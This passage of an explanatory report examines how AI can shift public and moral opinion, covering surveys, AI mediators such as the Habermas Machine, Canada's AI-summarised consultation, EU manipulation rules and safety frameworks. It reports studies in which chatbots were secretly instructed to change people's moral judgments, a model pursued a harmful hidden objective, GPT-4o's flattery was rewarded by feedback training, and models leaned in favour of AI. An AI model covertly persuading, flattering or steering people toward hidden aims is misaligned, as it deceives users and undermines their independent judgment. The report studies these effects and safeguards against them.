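Researchers have also measured stated attitudes, which move in bursts. American concern about AI rose by 14 points in eight months and then stayed level for three years. Opposition to new data centres, which AI companies depend on, rose even faster. In Annenberg's surveys it went from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. Among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, opposition rose by 12.5 points, which shows that individuals had changed their answers. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country did not change detectably.

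So people's attitude to one consequence of AI can change a lot in a few months while their general attitude stays the same. Many of these answers are also not very settled. The correlation between people's answers about data centres in the two surveys was only 0.55, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

None of these surveys measures deeper values. Someone who becomes more worried about AI may care about privacy as much as before but have learned that chatbots keep records of what people type. To find a change in values, researchers would have to ask people, without mentioning AI, how much weight they give to privacy, human contact or doing their own work, and repeat the questions for years. They would then have to show that AI caused any change, which proved very hard with the contraceptive pill even after four decades of data.

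Researchers can also study changes in opinion through texts. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) uses large collections of writing, and records of which words people associate, to trace how concepts gained moral meaning over time. A method like this could date a shift in moral language without a survey planned in advance. As people publish more text written with AI, however, it will be harder to tell whether such a shift began with the writers or with the models.

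### An experiment on moral judgments

One experiment comes closer to measuring values than the surveys do, though it covers only 53 people over two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral certain acts were, on a scale from 1 to 9. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who has performed poorly.

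The participant then talked through eight scenarios with chatbots, speaking aloud and reading the replies. For four of them, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change her judgment. It argued for leniency if she had rated an act above 5, for a stricter view if she had rated it below 5, and in a random direction if she had rated it exactly 5. For the other four, a second chatbot kept to neutral subjects. She rated the scenarios again straight afterwards, and 47 of the participants rated them once more 14 to 16 days later.

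| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Judgments moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing and stayed there for two weeks. Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over that time, but the differences between the second and third ratings were too small to distinguish from chance. Even an unchanged effect would be notable, since political persuasion by AI lost more than half of its effect within a month.

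The experiment's design allows another explanation for the shift in ratings. The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. Someone who gives an act an 8 because she is in a bad mood will probably give it a 7 next time, regardless of any conversation in between. The average for the neutral conversations can't reveal this drift, because falls in high ratings would offset rises in low ones. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every scenario would have been more convincing. Since the neutral chatbot didn't discuss the moral question, the experiment also can't show how far people would have moved after simply thinking the case over.

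The evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is weak. They rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that participants had not noticed the attempt to persuade them. But people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

Even if the effect is entirely real, "moral values" is a strong term for what changed. A participant who hears that the manager's relative may deserve a second chance can judge him less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before. A shift in her views on how much he should be punished would be one sign of a deeper change, but the chatbot's effect on those views was small and inconsistent. The scenarios were also not about AI, and the chatbot had instructions that ordinary chatbots do not have. The experiment is best read as early evidence that a conversation can shift a moral verdict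 for a couple of weeks, and it needs to be repeated with many more people.

### Slow institutions and fast opinion

The usual argument for why the speed of adoption matters is that institutions take years to judge a technology, and their standards can change in that time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The duties on high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026, but the postponement moved most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. The duties on AI in schools will therefore take effect more than six years after the proposal. By then, parents, teachers and the officials who review the law will have had years to get used to whatever AI the schools have adopted. If they find it acceptable, some of their approval may come from habit.

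A slow legislative process also has advantages. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and a faster process would have produced a law without specific rules for the technology people were about to use most. A long procedure is meant to let legislators learn in this way, but a parliament keeps no record of what its members cared about at the start, so it is hard to tell whether they changed their minds because they learned something or because they got used to the technology.

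The main reply to the argument is that opinion can turn against a technology just as quickly. Opposition to data centres grew by 12 points in about four months, and the share of young Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose by 11 points in a year. If standards move that fast against a technology, an institution that takes six years to reach a judgment might end up too strict. On this view, speed makes the final judgment less predictable but doesn't bias it in the technology's favour.

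That is a fair reply about stated attitudes, and the American surveys support it. It applies less well to habits and to slow changes in what people care about. People who object to a data centre know what they are objecting to and whom to tell, because it has an address, a planning application and neighbours who can see it being built. There is no similar public process when families stop doing homework together. Backlash also hasn't stopped people from using AI so far, and every new user adds to the number who would find it inconvenient to give up. A government could face a public that grows more hostile to AI in surveys while depending on it more in practice, and these two trends would seem to justify different decisions.

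## An AI mediator in group deliberation

A government in that position could seek advice from a minipublic, a small, randomly selected group of citizens who deliberate on a question using balanced evidence. France, Canada and Iceland have held large citizens' assemblies of this kind on national policy. But assemblies are slow and expensive, and some members' views get more attention than others'. Researchers and governments have therefore begun using AI to draft a group's conclusions, guide its discussions or summarise what thousands of people have written. An AI system used in these ways can affect a decision even if nobody in the group has ever asked a chatbot for advice.

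### From five opinions to one statement

The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, built by a team at Google DeepMind. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

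1. About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. Software counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several winning statements.
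5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members also rank.
7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. The members know that an algorithm writes the statements, and they never talk to one another. DeepMind trained the two models on ratings and rankings from 2,473 earlier participants to produce statements that people will endorse.

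### Three residents and three statements

To see how the voting works, suppose three residents of the invented town discuss AI tutors and the first model drafts three statements.

- A: Every school should keep the tutors.
- B: Schools should keep the tutors only for pupils who have fallen behind.
- C: Schools should drop the tutors and hire more teachers.

The second model predicts these rankings.

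| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | A | B | C |
| Teacher | C | B | A |
| Neighbour | B | A | C |

Counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. The teacher and the neighbour prefer B to A, and the mother and the neighbour prefer B to C, so B wins both comparisons by two votes to one and is chosen. If no statement beats all the others, the method compares the chains of wins that connect them. Near-identical drafts cannot split the vote under this method, which is useful because a language model can easily write the same thing in several ways.

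One wrong prediction could change the result. If the second model predicted that the neighbour preferred A to B, A would beat both B and C. The result could also change if the first model never drafted B. A would then beat C by two to one, and the group's statement would support tutors in every school, although two of the three members would have preferred B. Members can correct some of these mistakes when they rank the statements themselves, but they can't vote for a statement they never see, so they would have to ask for it in their critiques.

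A member could also mislead the system. If the mother wrote as though she disliked B even more than C, C would beat B, while B would still beat A and A would still beat C. B would no longer beat both other options, so her favourite would have a chance of winning.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, including those who supplied the AI's training data. In one experiment, they recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators were trained and offered a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were not professionals, and this experiment left out the critiques, so the result shows only that the AI was somewhat better than motivated amateurs at writing a first draft.

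The researchers also measured agreement within groups as the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. A group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Groups' scores rose by about 8 points on average after they used the machine. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. It seemed to rise when a group preferred its human mediator's statement, so having a mediator may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

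After the critiques, minority views had more weight in the written statements than their share of the group. In groups that disagreed, an average of 29% of members were in the minority, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But when people changed their minds, they moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in about 30% of discussions, and the minority in 20–26%.

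The last experiment was a citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that assemblies usually hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

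A shift from 39% to 51% turns a minority into a majority, so it matters whether the machine caused it. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way more often than the members' own opinions did. They found no clear link. This counts against a strong bias in the statements, but the check could have missed a weak one, and it would not detect an option that the machine had left out. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so there was no comparison with an assembly that did not use it.

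### The case for AI mediators

The political scientist James Fishkin has argued that a democracy struggles to combine wide participation, careful deliberation and an equal say for everyone. An election gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require anyone to deliberate carefully. An assembly does, but it includes only a few people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the experiments, argues that AI could ease this conflict. In its hypothetical example, 1,000 residents join 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level.

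This is still a proposal, since the original experiments used groups of at most five. Tessler and colleagues warn that statements a machine writes to win the approval of a very large group might be short and bland. A summary of 1,000 opinions would also be hard to check.

Speed is another attraction. The follow-up describes how American patients, doctors and advocates took 20 years to work out fairer rules for allocating donated kidneys. A decision about AI that took that long would be out of date well before it was finished. A town could reconsider its AI tutors every year with a mediator that writes a draft in seconds.

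AI can also help people deliberate without writing their conclusions for them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), by researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT, tested a chatbot that helped people think through their own views before a group discussion. In an experiment with 1,173 people, groups that had used the chatbot had modestly better discussions than groups whose members had reflected without help or not at all, especially when members disagreed. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested messages to one person in a divisive political conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither person's policy positions changed.

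### Attempts to repeat and extend the results

Later research is less encouraging about how much a mediator improves a group's decisions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had to choose the best city for a sporting event, using information spread unevenly among its members. Members shared more of what they knew when GPT-4o was the facilitator, but neither an AI nor a human facilitator significantly changed which city the groups chose.

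*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) re-ran the Habermas Machine's method with small, openly available models. Increasing the number of drafts from one to 50 brought no clear improvement, although DeepMind had found that choosing among drafts did the most to win people's endorsement. The two results are hard to compare because software scored the new statements and DeepMind had specially trained its second model to predict people's rankings.

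*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, since an AI mediator still requires participants to read, write and come back. Shao (2026) gives a reason for caution in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. Shao assigned AI agents the answers that members of 100 human groups had given to a logic puzzle before discussing it. In two follow-up analyses, added to make the comparison fairer, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. A council that replaced its residents with such agents might find a consensus that the residents would not have reached.

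Others object to making consensus the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record where members disagree. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a designer could instead instruct the machine to highlight disagreement. If 60 residents want AI tutors and 40 don't, one instruction could produce a moderate statement that most of them can accept. The other could produce a clear account of why they are divided, which the council would probably read very differently.

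Public bodies already use AI in citizen participation, though mostly for simpler tasks than mediation. In the cases covered by Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026), which span 22 countries, AI often sorts and summarises comments, translates them or answers citizens' questions. The London borough of Camden has gone further towards deliberation. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, over 1,200 residents said what mattered to them in adult social care, and 41 of them then discussed it in three online sessions. Participants liked the sessions, but several would have preferred to see one another during the audio-only parts.

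### Canada's consultation on AI

In October 2025 Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, asked the public to help shape a national AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports 64,600 responses from more than 11,300 participants. Models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sorted the responses by theme and sentiment, and human reviewers checked and refined the results. The ministry used the same method on 32 reports from a panel of experts. It acknowledged, in a statement quoted in BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, that some of the models' text went into the published summary, either paraphrased or word for word.

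The ministry said its system put at least 90% of responses in the right category, so up to about 6,500 could have been misclassified. That would matter little if the errors were random, but a good deal if they favoured one side. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that the ministry did not publish its prompts or explain how it measured success. The summary also rarely gives numbers, so readers can't tell whether 50 people or 5,000 raised a concern.

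The summary reports strong scepticism about generative AI, along with fears of job losses, environmental harm and a financial bubble. The main complaint about the summary is that it understated disagreement. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the ministry's account of the expert reports with the reports themselves. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would hurt Canadian companies. Geist found that the ministry's account left out most of this dispute.

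Geist relied on summaries from ChatGPT and Perplexity for his comparison, so his evidence has a similar weakness. Officials also write cautious summaries without AI, and this government wanted a strategy that many groups could support, so models, reviewers or officials could each have removed the disagreement. Geist could at least make the comparison because the government had published the experts' reports, but the government had not published the public's responses.

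### Where a mediator can steer a group

An organiser can influence the outcome of a deliberation by choosing the questions. One of the Canadian consultation's aims was to learn how to "accelerate the safe adoption of AI", which takes adoption for granted. AI can also influence which questions are asked. DeepMind had a language model generate 10,000 questions from 175 human examples, and people then vetted them. The experiments did not test whether a different choice of questions would have changed what groups concluded.

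An AI mediator could also influence a group through the evidence it shows members. The Habermas Machine supplies no evidence, but Tessler and colleagues suggest that a future version could provide an AI expert for members to consult. They warn that this expert could lead people to predetermined conclusions. No experiment described here tests this in a deliberating group. The closest result is the small effect that GPT-4o's historical summaries had on individual readers.

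When a model drafts the statements, the choice of model can affect their content. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) compared three commercial models and found that ChatGPT's proposals stayed closer to participants' original opinions than those from Mistral and AI21. Participants eventually reached consensus with all three. DeepMind's check is the most direct test for slanted drafts, but it covered only one system.

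A model may also predict some people's preferences better than others'. Tessler and colleagues accept that it is likely to make errors about people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. The British transport ministry found a related problem in a tool that assigns consultation responses to themes. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, the tool was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups, though people review the list of themes before the ministry uses it.

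*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of steering. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation budget among three charities, and their answers affected how the researchers gave away $7,200. In the larger of two studies, 675 people held some discussions without a facilitator and others with Google's Gemini as facilitator. Gemini either summarised the discussion or intervened when it went badly, for example when people agreed without giving reasons.

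The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high. But the average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points lower with the other facilitator. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators made members' unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeating them. If so, a mediator can change a decision even if it has no bias on the subject.

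The researchers had not planned this analysis, which made 18 comparisons, one for each of nine charities under each of two facilitators. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as these in fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain them even across 18. But the discussions were very short, and other tasks might produce smaller shifts or none.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, yet members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. A council that judged its mediator by whether participants liked it would have missed both the shift in money and the lack of improvement in how equally members spoke.

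### When the group is deciding about AI

None of these experiments asked groups whether to adopt AI. On most subjects a mediator might lean either way or not at all, but there is already evidence that models' advice and estimates are biased in favor of AI, although their essays about AI's effect on society were mostly neutral. A mediator with that bias might draft three versions of keeping the tutors and one of dropping them. The Schulze method would stop the three similar drafts from splitting the vote, but the group still could not choose a compromise that was never drafted.

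The company behind the mediator may also have an interest in the result. Another aim of the Canadian consultation was to learn how to "scale Canadian AI champions". A model from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, helped to summarise opinions on whether the government should support companies like Cohere. There is no sign that this affected the summary, and three other companies' models did the same work. But all four companies sell AI, so using several models does less to balance their interests than it would on a question unrelated to AI.

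An AI company can also influence which forms of participation exist. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to help decide how generative AI should behave. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that the projects shared several rarely stated assumptions. Moats and Ganguly encourage other approaches, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

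Even if the mediator were perfectly neutral, using AI could also skew who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Suppose the town is evenly divided on AI tutors, and 10% of supporters accept an invitation to an AI-mediated assembly but only 7% of opponents do. Supporters would then make up 59% of those who accept. Losing some AI sceptics might hardly affect the result of an assembly on social care, but in one on AI tutors it would remove part of one side before the discussion began.

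For those who do come, the mediator is also an example of the technology they are judging. A resident who had never used AI might reasonably learn from it that a model can summarise an argument well. She might also conclude that AI makes discussions fairer, as many of Parisi and colleagues' participants did, when the mediator had only made the discussion feel fairer.

Human mediators also have opinions about AI. Outside judges in the DeepMind experiments thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to reflect the writer's own view. But 100 human mediators would probably lean in different directions. If each ran one table and shifted its result by about 10 points in a random direction, the average over the 100 tables would typically be off by only about 1 point. If the same model ran every table and shifted each result by 2.5 points in favour of AI, the average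 would be off by 2.5 points, however many tables there were.

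## Rules and procedures that could protect collective judgment

A slight bias in one widely used model does not average out, so a town can't remove it by holding more discussions. Laws can limit what AI systems may do to people's judgment, and a council can organise its decision so that any influence becomes visible in time. Most existing rules protect the arguments people hear, but few protect people's preferences, and a council has to protect its measures largely by itself.

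### The European ban on manipulation

The strongest legal limit is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the prohibition applies only if four conditions are all met.

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
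2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

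There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats as a fifth condition.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, though a provider may escape it if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback can reward them, which is close to OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery. The Commission also describes a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so risks serious harm such as suicidal behaviour. In extreme cases, the ban can therefore protect preferences as well as arguments.

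The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI would probably not cover a chatbot that leans one way by default. If a chatbot regularly left out the strongest objection when residents asked about AI tutors, a regulator might call that deceptive, since European consumer law recognises that accurate information can mislead people, depending on how a trader presents it. But a lean that moves readers by two or three points on a 100-point scale hardly impairs anyone's ability to decide. Significant harm would be even harder to show. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and mentions broader harm to society mainly as something that can accompany these. A town that keeps tutors it would otherwise have dropped has not obviously suffered any of them. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the similar example of profiling people for political messages, which affects them significantly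 without causing significant harm.

There are good reasons for a high threshold. The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion, and a regulator who could punish one-sided arguments would soon be judging political campaigns. The Commission asks for a narrow reading, partly because the fines are high. Its guidelines are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, so courts may set a different threshold. The 2026 amendments added bans on sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on child abuse material, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, but they did not broaden the ban on manipulation.

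The Act also classes AI systems meant to influence an election or referendum as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. Lawmakers postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027. The duties depend on a system's intended purpose, so they would not cover a general-purpose chatbot with an unintended bias either.

### Labels, live warnings and outside tests

Disclosure is a milder remedy. Under Article 50 of the Act, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. Organisations must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label what it produces, so a resident could send the council an unlabelled letter written by a chatbot.

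Labels on AI-written messages may do little for the people being persuaded, because in the experiments described earlier, AI persuaded people about as well when they knew it was AI. Labels could be more useful to officials. India's telecoms regulator could see where the mass messages it received came from, and a label would give a council some of the same information. But if officials took labelled letters less seriously, labels would harm residents who struggle to write and use a chatbot to express their own views. Dishonest senders would leave the label off. To find out what people think, a council could instead telephone a random sample of letter-writers.

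Labels identify the author but not the author's aims. The short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested also covered motives, and it roughly halved the persuasion. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that comments on a conversation as it happens. When a reply contains a tactic such as flattery or an appeal to authority, the interface names the tactic, highlights the words, and explains what hidden goal it may serve.

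Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. People who saw the interface's comments about manipulation moved 78% less towards that objective than people who did not. Those who saw the comments also rated the model as less reliable and its advice as less usable, which was fair for this model. But every participant talked to a manipulative model, so the experiment can't show how often the interface would wrongly flag an honest one, or how much useful advice people would then reject. A default lean would also be harder to catch, because the interface can't highlight an argument that the model leaves out.

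Independent testers could look for missing arguments across thousands of answers. *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a precedent on another subject. The Meta Oversight Board found that major models were more likely to refuse to criticise restrictive governments and leaders. Anthropic's Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the king of Thailand or China's leader. A user who asked for only one of these pamphlets could not have noticed the pattern.

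A test of models' stance on AI could work in the same way, by changing only the industry. For example, testers could describe 500 incidents twice, once as the fault of an AI developer and once as the fault of a carmaker, and ask whether the government should respond with stricter rules. If a model recommends stricter rules in 60% of the carmaker versions and 45% of the AI developer versions, the gap is 15 percentage points. Independent experts would have to answer the same questions, because the two industries may need different rules. Testers could also ask the model to write a letter for each side of a local dispute and compare how strong the letters are.

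Such tests are fairly cheap, but testers would need to repeat them whenever a company updates its model. Companies could also train models to do well on the published questions, so testers would have to keep some questions secret. It also matters who pays the testers. The Oversight Board examined several companies' models, but it was created and is financed by Meta, which makes its own models. A town would be wiser to rely on testers with no stake in AI sales, or on several groups with opposing interests.

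### What AI companies promise to test for

AI companies already test new models for dangerous abilities before release, under policies known as frontier safety frameworks. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model would reach the highest risk level for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

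OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category. OpenAI tracks an ability under the framework only if the danger it poses meets five criteria (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

- There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
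- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The harm would be new, meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way without advanced AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to put right.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not explain which ones it failed. Severity and immediacy are more likely obstacles than measurability, since researchers have already measured AI persuasion in tens of thousands of people. A gradual shift in public opinion does not kill thousands of people at once, and later arguments may reverse it. The criteria are better suited to explosions and epidemics than to damage to how a society makes decisions.

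OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. It forbids people to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigates influence operations, and argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He noted that OpenAI had even left persuasion off its new list of abilities that need more research.

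Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, adding to expected harm on a severe scale.

Regulation has since led OpenAI to address the subject again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, a category that includes campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. OpenAI sets three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

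OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because the harm from a persuasive model depends on who uses it and how many people it reaches, and a test before release can't reveal either. Monitoring is good at finding outsiders who misuse a model, such as a network of fake accounts. It is much less likely to find a bias in the company's own product, because conversations affected by the bias look like ordinary use. DeepMind's threshold has the same gap, since it concerns misuse and severe harm. If OpenAI's or Google's models slightly favoured lenient rules for AI companies, neither framework would clearly require the company to check for that bias.

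### Slowing changes in what people want

China has the most direct rules about AI and preferences. Its rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or get them addicted. It also required companies to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and make it easy to leave a conversation.

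Kirk and colleagues' trial supports rules that focus on design, because the versions that encouraged a relationship left people more interested in AI companionship. Time limits look less promising. The 28-day ChatGPT trial seems to have changed some people's preferences even though it required only five minutes of use a day, and someone who did the minimum would never have seen a reminder set to appear after two hours.

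A company also has to monitor its users' feelings closely to notice dependence, and many people would reasonably object to that. The Chinese draft banned content that endangered national security, so the state would protect people from a company's influence while strengthening its own. Some people may enjoy a companion chatbot while understanding what it is, and a rule against deceptive design would leave them freer to make that choice than a rule about how attached people may become.

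A simpler option for public bodies is to introduce a system in stages. The people who start later form a comparison group whose habits the system has not yet changed. If officials choose the groups by lot, the two should be similar at the outset, and later differences are good evidence of what the system did. Mexico introduced its welfare programme Progresa this way in 1998. Of 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 began first and 186 joined about a year and a half later, which let economists measure how much the payments raised school attendance.

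Officials have to create a comparison group, whose members get the technology later, before everyone has adopted it. Even then, a town can withhold only its own AI system from the group. People in the group can still use chatbots at home, so the comparison measures the effect of the town's system, not of AI in general.

### Fixing the criteria before adoption

Measures are the easiest of the three channels to protect. A council can publish what it will count as success before it signs a contract, and choose outcomes that don't depend on users' ratings. Then neither the company nor the council can search the results for a number that has improved and call it success.

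Medical research provides some evidence that registering a study's main outcome in advance matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 trials found a benefit. Other things changed too, including the standard treatments that new ones had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

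User ratings are still worth collecting, because people know whether a system is slow or confusing. But OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up buttons shows that a system can raise its ratings by pleasing the people who give them. A council that asked students only how they felt after each chat would also have missed the British Columbia finding that the chatbot relieved loneliness no better than a journal.

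The main objection to fixed criteria is that they preserve the standards of people who have never used the technology. Few people in 1990, for example, would have included a right to be forgotten in a list of criteria for the internet. A council can let people add criteria later, as long as it dates each addition and keeps reporting the original ones. Readers can then see whether a system met the original criteria, the later ones or both. Schools may also neglect whatever is not on the list, so outside examiners should check some other outcomes without announcing them in advance.

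### A school system considers AI counsellors

These safeguards work better together. Suppose a school system with 50 schools of equal size is considering an AI counsellor, a chatbot that pupils can talk to about exam stress, friendships or trouble at home. Each school keeps its human counsellor. The council might proceed as follows.

1. Before it chooses a product, it publishes its criteria. For example, pupils' scores on a standard distress questionnaire must improve, and pupils in serious trouble must not wait longer to see a human. The council also asks parents and older pupils how much weight they give to speed, confidentiality and human contact.
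2. At a public draw, 40 schools are selected to start in September, and the other 10 wait a year.
3. Examiners with no ties to the company collect the results from all 50 schools. Those who score the questionnaires do not know which schools have the AI counsellor.
4. After a year, the council draws a minipublic of 60 people by lot, 30 from families at schools with the AI counsellor and 30 from families still waiting.
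5. A small team that includes supporters and opponents writes the evidence for the minipublic. It then asks models from several companies what it has left out, publishes their answers, and decides for itself what to add.
6. The contract ends on a fixed date. To keep the AI counsellor, the council has to vote for it again.

The order of work in the fifth step matters because, if a model wrote the first draft, the team would probably correct its errors but might not notice an argument it had omitted. People who start without AI have their own list of arguments to compare with the models' answers. Rival models often lean the same way, so using several helps less than it seems to, and agreement among them should not settle a dispute. For the same reason, the minipublic would do well to have human facilitators, even though AI mediators have had some success on other subjects.

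If the council dismisses its human counsellors in the first year, it will have nothing to return to when it votes on renewal, and the end date will mean little. It therefore has to pay for both the counsellors and the AI system during the trial, which is the largest cost of the procedure. It should also make sure that pupils' records are not stored in a format only the company can read.

In Europe, the AI Act also bans emotion recognition in education except for medical or safety reasons, and defines it as inferring feelings from biometric data. An AI counsellor that infers a pupil's distress from her voice could break this rule, while one that only reads what she types probably would not.

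Even a comparison of 50 schools gives only a rough estimate. If schools' approval rates typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the counsellor, the difference between the 40 schools and the 10 would have a margin of error of about 7 points. An even split of 25 and 25 would reduce that to about 5.5 points, but 15 more schools would have to wait. Either design could detect a large change in opinion but could miss a change of three points.

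### Why the results must be split

At the end of the trial, the council holds a vote among parents. Suppose every family votes once, so 80% of the voters are users. Among users, 65% approve of the AI counsellor, compared with 40% of the families still waiting.

| | Share of voters | Approve | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families with the AI counsellor | 80% | 65% | 52 points |
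| Families still waiting | 20% | 40% | 8 points |
| All families | 100% | 60% | 60 points |

(0.80 × 65) + (0.20 × 40) = 60

A vote before adoption might have shown 42% support for the AI counsellor. If the council announces only the final total, people will see a comfortable majority, but they will not learn that it did not exist a year earlier or that there is no majority among people who have not used the system.

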